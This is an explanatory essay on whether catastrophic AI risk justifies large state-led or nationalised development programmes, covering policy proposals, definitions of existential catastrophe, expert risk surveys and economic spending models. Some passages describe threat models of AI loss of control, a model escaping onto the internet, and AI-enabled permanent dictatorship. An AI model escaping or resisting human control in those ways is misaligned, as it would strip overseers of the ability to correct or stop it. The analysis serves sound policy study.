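# Civilisational stakes as a justification for large state-led technology programmes

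## The argument in outline and where it has been used

Some technologies are so powerful that a serious mistake with them could do humanity irreversible harm. Nuclear weapons are the usual example, and many researchers and officials now place advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same class. Some of them conclude that the state should lead the technology's development through a mission-scale programme, meaning a publicly directed effort with one defined goal, a deadline and a budget that is a visible share of national income. They want money and urgency on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or of Apollo, which put people on the Moon. The stakes argument is this reasoning from the risk of irreversible harm to the conclusion that a state should run such a programme.

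People draw two conclusions from the argument. The scale conclusion is that the stakes warrant a very large public effort. The control conclusion is that the stakes warrant putting development under one authority. A regulator that inspects many competing companies is not one authority in this sense, since the companies still decide what to build. A large effort doesn't require central control, because a government could spend as much as the Manhattan Project did on grants to hundreds of university laboratories. It is easy to assume that the first conclusion implies the second, partly because the Manhattan Project had both an enormous budget and a single general, Leslie Groves, in charge.

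Today's debate is mostly about AI, and it has its own vocabulary. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is one that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing fears that AI will soon be able to train a more powerful successor on its own, which could speed up progress so much that humans lose control. The earliest estimates it mentions point to the summer of 2027.

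Economists and decision theorists use expected value to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10, so paying $5 to remove that chance is a good deal. If the possible loss is enormous, even a small cut in its probability can be worth a lot of money.

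### The five premises

Advocates rarely spell the argument out in full. Its complete form has five premises:

1. Mishandling the technology could cause irreversible harm to humanity.
2. Existing firms, markets and agencies will probably mishandle it.
3. A mission-scale state programme would lower the danger.
4. No arrangement that spreads control more widely would do nearly as well.
5. The programme adds less danger than it removes.

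Premises 1 to 3 lead to the scale conclusion by way of expected value. Write *L* for the size of the loss, *p* for the probability of suffering it if nothing changes, and *q* for the probability with the programme in place. The programme is worth its cost *C* when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Premise 1 makes *L* very large, premise 2 makes *p* too high to ignore, and premise 3 makes *q* smaller than *p*. If the loss is large enough, a modest reduction in risk justifies a very large budget. The calculation does not depend on who holds the technology.

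In May 2023, a sociologist writing in Salon proposed a "San Francisco Project", an international scientific programme, more ambitious than the Manhattan Project, to work out how to build AI safely. It could be a single facility cut off from outside networks, a set of major grants to university laboratories, or a series of cash prizes, perhaps with a billion dollars for a complete solution. The author would accept any of these, so the proposal supports the conclusion about scale but leaves open who should control the programme.

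The control conclusion requires a comparison between different ways of running the effort, as some invented figures show. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if nothing changes. A large programme spread over many labs, with common safety rules, would cut it to 7 per cent. A single authority would cut it to 6 per cent but add a 2 per cent chance that whoever runs it seizes power for good. If that outcome is as bad as the catastrophe, the total risk under the single authority is about 8 per cent. Both programmes are safer than doing nothing, so the scale conclusion stands. Premise 5 also holds, because the single authority removes four percentage points of risk and adds two. The control conclusion still fails, because the programme with many labs leaves less risk. If that programme had cut the risk only to 9.5 per cent, the single authority would have been the better choice.

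Nobody has real figures to replace these, and researchers who have studied the comparison are unsure of the result. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it very unclear whether merging Western AGI development into one project would be good or bad overall. Its tentative guess is that a merger would be bad, because it would concentrate power. It recommends working to improve either arrangement rather than making a single project more likely.

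Power over AI is already concentrated. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of frontier labs with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because they too are single individuals, and their decisions to release a model could eventually harm millions of people. An advocate of state control can fairly reply to Forethought's worry that some concentration exists whatever the government does. The case for state control then depends on whether a state monopoly would be more or less dangerous than a few powerful companies under public rules.

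### Three aims

Advocates use the argument to support three aims: building the technology before a rival does, building it safely, and building defences against it. Premise 1 means something different for each aim, because the advocates of each have a different irreversible harm in mind.

For those who want to build first, the harm is that a hostile state gets the technology and dominates everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out what must be true for building superintelligence first to make sense. The technology must give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains, and a way to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. Without claiming that these conditions hold, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect a race to bring a high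 risk of war, of loss of control and of concentrated power at home. If they are right, premise 5 is doubtful for any programme built to win a race, even one that spreads its money over many companies.

People who want to build the technology safely worry about the technology itself, whoever owns it. In their view, an American system that escapes control is no better than a Chinese one. They want the money to go to testing, security, and research on making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment. Speed matters to them only because the safety work has to be finished before somebody builds a dangerous system.

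A defensive programme starts from the assumption that somebody will build the technology anyway. It would fund work such as repairing vulnerable software or protecting against engineered diseases, and it might not need to build a frontier model. The nearest example so far came from a company, not a state. As The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Defence also supports the control conclusion less than any other aim does, because thousands of separate organisations have to protect their own systems.

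These aims can conflict, because a programme racing a rival has a reason to cut safety testing short. Yet people often conflate them, and the essay in The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for doing so in public. It argues that the company tends to merge the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. The essay warns that Beijing will then see every American safety measure as an attempt at containment, which could leave both countries less secure.

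### From the atomic bomb to Hammond's proposal

The atomic bomb is the original case of building before a rival. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany was showing an interest in uranium. The letter's backers feared a German bomb rather than a danger to humanity from the technology itself. Apollo fits the argument less well. President Kennedy justified it in 1961 as part of the contest with the Soviet Union for the world's opinion, and a Soviet landing on the Moon would have humiliated the United States without irreversibly harming humanity. Later advocates use Apollo as evidence for premise 3, that a state can reach a very hard technical goal on a deadline.

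Samuel Hammond brought the argument to AI policy in May 2023, first in an essay for *Politico* and then, in more detail, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He thought that powerful AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons unless people could be sure of controlling it. Forecasters at the time expected a weak form of AGI in 2026, and the usual government process of interagency consultation and public comment seemed too slow. He also thought companies would not pay for experiments with no commercial value, such as deliberately training a badly behaved model to study it, or building a less efficient model because its workings are easier to understand.

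The project would have five functions. It would bring together the leaders of the top AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. It would build government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety research and to train and test their riskiest models in those data centres. It would give outside scientists access to large models to study how the models work. Finally, it would give the government its own computing platform for training models, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

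Hammond also sorted AI work into three tiers, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Low-risk work, which covered almost all existing commercial products, would carry on as before. Companies building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans, accept audits and keep the models' internal parameters private. Only the most dangerous training runs would have to take place in government data centres. This is a limited version of the control conclusion, because one authority would oversee the riskiest work but the companies would remain privately owned and keep the rest of the work.

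Hammond's aim was safety, but he did not want to slow the technology down. He wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could afford, so that researchers would learn what such models can do years before they reached the market. He put the price at several billion dollars, against about $24 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project. He conceded that the work might accidentally produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, but argued that it was better to run that risk under controlled conditions. This is a defence of premise 5, and its strength depends on how secure the facilities are.

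### The Commission's recommendation

Eighteen months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made the argument with a different aim. The first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted to approve the report. Its definition of AGI included the ability to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which goes well beyond the usual definition and is closer to superintelligence.

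The Commission justified the programme by appealing to the balance of power. In the report's chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), it argued that whichever country leads in key technologies will shift that balance in its favour, especially where being first brings a lasting advantage. But the same chapter found that the United States was ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. These findings count against premise 2, because they suggest that American companies were already ahead without a state programme. A journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter on the day of publication called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare".

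The Commission's Manhattan Project recommendation asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Commission also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of the queue at American suppliers. It did not propose anything like a single authority. Yet *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the recommendation as a centralised, state-led effort. That impression seems to come more from the name of the wartime project than from anything the Commission asked for.

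Michael Kuiken, one of two commissioners interviewed by Axios (2025), said that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that Apollo and the Manhattan Project had also been carried out through contracts with industry. The interviewer then asked how the commissioners had weighed the danger of humans losing control of AGI. Kuiken answered that he would rather the United States government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. This is a reason to want to build AGI before China does, but it does not address loss of control, which would threaten Americans whichever government had built the system.

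### The nationalisation debate of 2026

The analogy still caught on. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and by September 2026 Gibbons found the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons everywhere in government rhetoric and policy debate. The White House now says on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win it.

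In 2026 the discussion moved from public programmes to public ownership. Around the start of March, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that building AGI might be better as a government project. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would move half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund, and days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in the companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that both wanted the public to share in the profits. Neither plan depends on premise 1, because AI profits could be worth sharing even if AI posed no danger to humanity.

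In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into something like national laboratories if investors abandon them, so that the models serve the public instead of shareholders. They consider the pursuit of AGI fanciful. Some supporters of public ownership therefore reject the stakes argument outright, and a poll showing support for nationalisation would be weak evidence of how many people accept that argument's premises.

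In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) starts from the stakes. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and calls for the government to seize the companies without paying for them. He also suspects that some of these predictions are marketing or outright fraud. Even if the researcher's estimate is right, it supports only premise 1 and perhaps premise 2. A seized company would have the same models and much the same staff, so the case for seizure also depends on showing that the government would handle the models more safely.

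Opponents of nationalisation dispute the premises about government. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, responded to the June proposals in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. It rejects the assumption, which all the proposals share, that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. The institute expects political control to bring favouritism, stagnation and censorship, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Others accept that the danger is grave but still do not want the state to build the technology. Hashim and colleagues report that in November 2026 California proposed emergency shutdowns of AI systems and independent monitors at the labs. Rules like these would leave development with private companies, so anyone defending premise 4 has to show that such rules would reduce the danger much less than a single state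 project would.

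## What civilisational stakes and irreversible failure mean

When people call the stakes of a technology civilisational, they may mean anything from the end of the human species to the decline of one country. Premise 1 is narrower and requires a harm to humanity as a whole that nobody can later undo. Philosophers have tried to define exactly which harms qualify.

### From a setback to extinction

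Much of the literature starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently destroy most of its potential for good. If either happens, it is an existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines such a catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately because it would also destroy that potential.

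Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never gets close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could have reached. In a flawed realisation, it gets close, but in a way that wastes most of the value, for example because machines without consciousness have replaced people. In subsequent ruination, humanity gets close with good prospects and then destroys them.

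A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom explains why the possibility of recovery matters with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and the surviving 1 per cent could have descendants throughout that time.

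Civilisational collapse, the loss of much of the world's economic and technological capacity, could be either kind of catastrophe. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a worldwide nuclear war, so anyone who calls a collapse permanent has to explain what would prevent rebuilding. Ord gave one possible explanation in an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books: the disaster might ruin the environment so badly that people would remain foragers forever. A temporary setback is much milder than any of these. A country may lose money, prestige or a decade of progress, but the effects fade and humanity's long-term prospects are about the same as before.

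### What was possible and what was expected

"Potential" is the difficult word in these definitions. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first interprets it as the best future that is still possible. Suppose that a totalitarian government takes over the world and people have a 1 per cent chance of ever overthrowing it. Because they might succeed, the best possible future is as good as before, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. Greaves concludes that the reading must be wrong, because a takeover like this is exactly what the concept is meant to cover.

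Greaves prefers to measure the loss against what people could expect before the event. Write *B* for the expected value of the future before it, *A* for the expected value after it, and *X* for the value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. An event that permanently lowers expected value is an existential catastrophe when

*B* − *A* > *α* × (*B* − *X*),

where *α* is whatever fraction counts as large. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but considers 50 per cent reasonable too.

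Suppose *B* is 100, *X* is 0, a future under permanent dictatorship is worth 5, and a successful revolt would restore the full 100. With a 1 per cent chance of a successful revolt, *A* is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The takeover has then destroyed about 94 per cent of the expected value and is an existential catastrophe by either threshold. With a 50 per cent chance, *A* would be 52.5, and the takeover would destroy 47.5 per cent of the expected value, just under the lower threshold. An advocate of the stakes argument therefore needs some reason to think recovery is unlikely, but doesn't have to prove that it is impossible.

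One could instead define an existential catastrophe by the loss that actually happens. A world dictatorship that fell after five years would then not have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts this as a reasonable definition, although nobody could be certain at the time of the takeover whether the takeover met it.

In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes for a revolt until they discover the truth years later. Their expectations collapse on that day, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Greaves therefore counts only the loss that an event would cause, not any loss that it only reveals. This distinction is useful in arguments about rivals, because a foreign laboratory's impressive new model may be alarming evidence about the future without doing any harm itself.

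The dictatorship in this example is a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that cannot be undone. Lock-in also matters to people who disagree with Bostrom about extinction. Some philosophers doubt that an early end to humanity would be enormously bad, for instance because they think that people who never exist lose nothing. Greaves expects that many of them would still consider a permanent tyranny a catastrophe. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object more broadly that the field's definitions assume one contested idea of a good future.

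### Four meanings of failure

"Failure", like "catastrophe", is ambiguous. It can mean that the government spends money on a programme and gets nothing usable, that a rival succeeds first, that somebody builds the technology and finds that it is unsafe, or that nobody ever builds it.

The harm from a programme that fails to deliver depends on what it was for. If it was meant to defend against engineered diseases, people remain exposed to them, but if it was meant to build a dangerous machine, its failure may leave everyone safer. A programme can also do harm by succeeding, if the technology it produces is unsafe. It can meet its deadline, stay within its budget, beat its rival and still release something nobody can control.

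Never building the technology could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's scheme, as a form of permanent stagnation, but only if it is literally never built. Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years brief compared with the time humanity may have. Believing that the stakes are enormous because the future is so long therefore gives someone little reason to hurry. People alive today may have other reasons, such as wanting new medicines in their own lifetimes.

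People can also learn from most failures. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a test in January 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and two astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969. Ord told Fitch that people have managed danger well by trial and error, but that an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to try again. He added that institutions determined never to fail might overreach and damage humanity's prospects in another way.

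### Five cases

A German atomic bomb in 1945 would have been much more than a national loss for the Allies. A government already committing genocide could have destroyed London or Moscow and bargained for its survival. The deaths would have been irreversible, but humanity as a whole might well have recovered. The United States lost its monopoly on the bomb in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. For its rule to last, the Nazi state would also have had to outlast Hitler and hold down a conquered continent. A German bomb is therefore best described as a global catastrophe with some chance, which nobody can now estimate, of becoming an existential one. Nuclear weapons also posed a danger to humanity that did not depend on who built them first. Bostrom points out that they need material that is rare and expensive to make. If anyone could have built one cheaply, civilisation might not have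 lasted.

If the Soviet Union had reached the Moon first, the loss would have been national and reversible. The Soviets had already launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in orbit in 1961, and the United States caught up within the decade.

Losing an AI race by six months is harder to classify. If AI improves gradually, the loser reaches the same capability half a year later, having lost some sales, prestige and military advantage. That loss is national and reversible. It becomes a loss for humanity only if the winner can use the six months to stop anyone from ever catching up, which would require the sudden leap in capability that Katzke and Futerman describe. The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years and did not bring permanent domination. But unlike atomic bombs, an AI system that trains its own successors might keep widening its owner's lead.

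An uncontrollable superintelligence would be a loss for everyone, including the country that built it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment. He wrote that most people could die if that happens, in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of such a loss of control "in the very near term". The deaths alone could amount to a global catastrophe, and the permanent loss of control would normally make it existential. However, Greaves allows that the replacement of humans by other beings need not be a catastrophe if those beings are intelligent and live good lives.

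A permanent world dictatorship would also be a human loss, because most citizens of the ruling country would live under it too. It is irreversible by definition, but it is uncertain whether any real dictatorship could be permanent. Past ones have ended through defeat, revolt or quarrels over the succession. AI could remove some of these threats by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs. Ord, who calls this outcome "a world in chains", told Fitch that present trends would not have to change much to make it technically possible.

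### From a national loss to a human one

Advocates of a large programme can shift from warning of a loss for one country to warning of a loss for all humanity. They begin by saying that if "we" lose the race, the result could be catastrophic, meaning that Americans would lose their economic and military leadership. Later they compare the danger with extinction, and "we" has come to mean everyone. The US-China commission's 2024 recommendation rested on the balance of power between two countries, so it supports a national case. Anyone who cites it to show that humanity's survival requires a Manhattan Project is making the same shift.

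Treating a rival's success as a permanent loss to humanity spoils the expected-value calculation, because the probability and the size of the loss must belong to the same event. A rival may be quite likely to build AGI first, and a permanent loss to humanity would be enormous. Multiplying the probability of the rival's success by the size of humanity's loss makes almost any budget look cheap.

The best reply is that a rival's victory could cause lock-in. A hostile government with the only superintelligence might use it to rule the world permanently, which Ord and Greaves would both call an existential catastrophe. This reply is sound, but it adds several uncertain steps to the argument. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival wins, a 25 per cent chance that winning gives it a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that it then takes over the world, and a 20 per cent chance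 that its rule proves permanent. These invented figures multiply to a 1 per cent chance of permanent rule. That is still an alarming risk to humanity and could justify a great deal of spending, but it is a fortieth of the 40 per cent the advocate started with.

The advocate must also subtract the chance that victory for the home country would end in lock-in. A survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* suggests that this chance is not negligible. The survey covered the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies, including the United States. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of them will become authoritarian by 2040. An authoritarian government is not necessarily permanent, but the forecast makes it hard to argue that only a foreign rival could cause lock-in. Rivalry itself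 also adds danger. Ord estimated in the interview with Fitch that perhaps a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if people could rule out war between great powers.

### What experts estimate

Several groups have asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About half answered a general question on the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

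*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about a disaster in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. It had used a similar threshold in a 2022 tournament, described by Hadshar, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) made forecasts and discussed them with each other.

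| Who answered | Outcome | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people, by 2100 | 12% |
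| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The central estimates hide deep disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of the researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Among the safety leaders, the middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group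 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent.

Some of the variation comes from who answers. The organisers of the safety leaders' survey acknowledge that people who already think the risk is serious are more likely to work on it. The audience at a Harvard event had also chosen to be there, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate was about 50 per cent before the talk began.

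The wording matters just as much. The tournament's experts thought extinction about a quarter as likely as the deaths of a tenth of humanity, so a figure for "catastrophe" can greatly overstate the risk of extinction. "Disempowerment" is even vaguer. One safety leader put extinction below 10 per cent and permanent disempowerment much higher, but did not think it would necessarily make the future bad. Another version of the 2023 question asked how likely an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, would be if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that 38 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

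Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are worried. Both have a point. The survey is decent evidence of what researchers believed in 2023, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check those beliefs against.

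Well-known individuals are no more consistent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates as high as 99.99 per cent, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the low end, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers a nuclear holocaust much more likely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, says 10 to 20 per cent but calls all such numbers wild guesses. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, which mostly answered close to 10 per cent, but they were probably repeating what people have written.

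Opinion may have moved since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Many of them may accept premise 1, but wanting to slow development is hardly support for a crash programme to build the technology.

The surveys estimate *p*, the probability of catastrophe, but the stakes argument also depends on *q*, the probability with a state programme in place. The 2026 panel's forecasts hint at how the two might differ. The median estimate rises from 2 per cent with slow AI progress to 10 per cent with rapid progress, because, the forecasters explained, faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If they are right, a programme that speeds up AI makes catastrophe less likely only if its safety work reduces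 the risk by more than the faster progress increases it.

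## How high stakes bear on how much to spend

Governments already put a price on small risks of death, because money spent making one road safer could have saved lives elsewhere. The same method can put a dollar figure on premises 1 to 3 of the stakes argument. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), applies the method to AI. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, applies it to nuclear war, pandemics and AI together.

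### The price of a small risk

Economists begin with what people would pay for their own safety. Some ask people directly, while others look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, or at how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

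If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. A programme that cuts the risk by a tenth, from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, is worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion for 340 million Americans. In the formula (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*, the fall in risk, *p* − *q*, is 0.001 and the loss, *L*, is $3.4 quadrillion. The country should pay at most $3.4 trillion for that reduction. The calculation does not estimate what the reduction would cost or show that anyone knows how to achieve it.

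The method is less reliable for large risks than for small ones. If someone pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, the same rate implies paying $1 million to avoid a 1-in-10 risk, and most people don't have that much. Even the $100,000 for a 1-in-100 risk is more than annual US GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. He points out that the money protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so people could spread the payments over a decade or two.

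### Jones's model

Jones at first thought the question was too open-ended for economics, but he then used Covid-19 as a benchmark. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by staying at home and closing businesses. Jones claims only that a society will pay that much, not that it was the right amount to spend on Covid. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade.

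In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years there is a single chance that AI kills everyone, and money spent on safety in the meantime makes that chance smaller. People should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does them no more good there than it would in consumption. That happens when

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*,

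where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of the money is *η*, the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. For a rough answer Jones takes a risk of 1 per cent, a life worth 180 years of consumption, and an *η* of 0.01. These multiply to 0.018, which means spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

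In the full model, Jones assumes that half of the 1 per cent risk would remain however much people spent, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total risk to 0.75 per cent. Although that reduction is small, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. For the United States that is about $4.6 trillion a year. The table shows how the best level of spending changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

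| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Future people count, equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Only the last row gives any weight to future generations. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable, again leaving future generations out. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero. For example, if spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, people are better off consuming the money and spending nothing on safety.

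Jones chose these ranges without any measurements of how well safety spending works, and the 8.1 per cent average depends on them. His simulations give equal weight to the possibilities that money can remove nearly all of the risk and that it can remove almost none. More pessimistic assumptions about safety research would lower the figure, possibly to zero. Jones's results are better evidence that the stakes could justify an enormous budget than that any particular budget is right.

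Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar figure with a different model. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on the lowest expert estimates of its probability, around 1 per cent. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payments make prosperity certain, so their figure is what complete safety would be worth if it could be bought.

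### A list of things to buy

Shulman and Thornley start with specific measures the US government could pay for, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, and a network that checks rivers and wastewater for new pathogens. The government could also take its nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, help to enforce the treaty against biological weapons, and fund research on AI safety and governance. The measures would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion.

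They assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a disaster. The package would then save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, they discount it by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. The package is worth buying even on these cautious assumptions. With the figures they find more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

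About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. That alone is more than the package costs, so the argument doesn't depend on benefits to future generations.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would prevent a disaster in at least one in a thousand of the ways the world might be, given what we know. They have firmer evidence for the pandemic measures. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. Nobody can check the AI measures against past disasters in this way.

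AI also accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, or $1 billion a year. That would still be a large increase, since Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year when they wrote, but it is a tiny share of American national income. Their study is good support for a large defensive effort spread over several dangers. The case for a mission-scale programme for AI alone has to rely on something like Jones's model, and therefore on his guesses about what the money would achieve.

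### Counting future generations

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, object that the main results of both studies leave out everyone who might live later. Parfit thought the loss of these people would be the worst part of extinction. Shulman and Thornley reply that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters in a democracy would not accept such sacrifices.

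A 2021 review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books shows how the sacrifices justified by reducing existential risk grow. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six this century. If it stays at that level, humanity can expect about six more centuries. Halving the risk permanently would raise this to 12 centuries, and removing all human-made risks, leaving only natural ones such as supervolcanoes, would raise it to 10,000. The safer humanity becomes, the more a further gain in safety is worth, so people will never have sacrificed enough.

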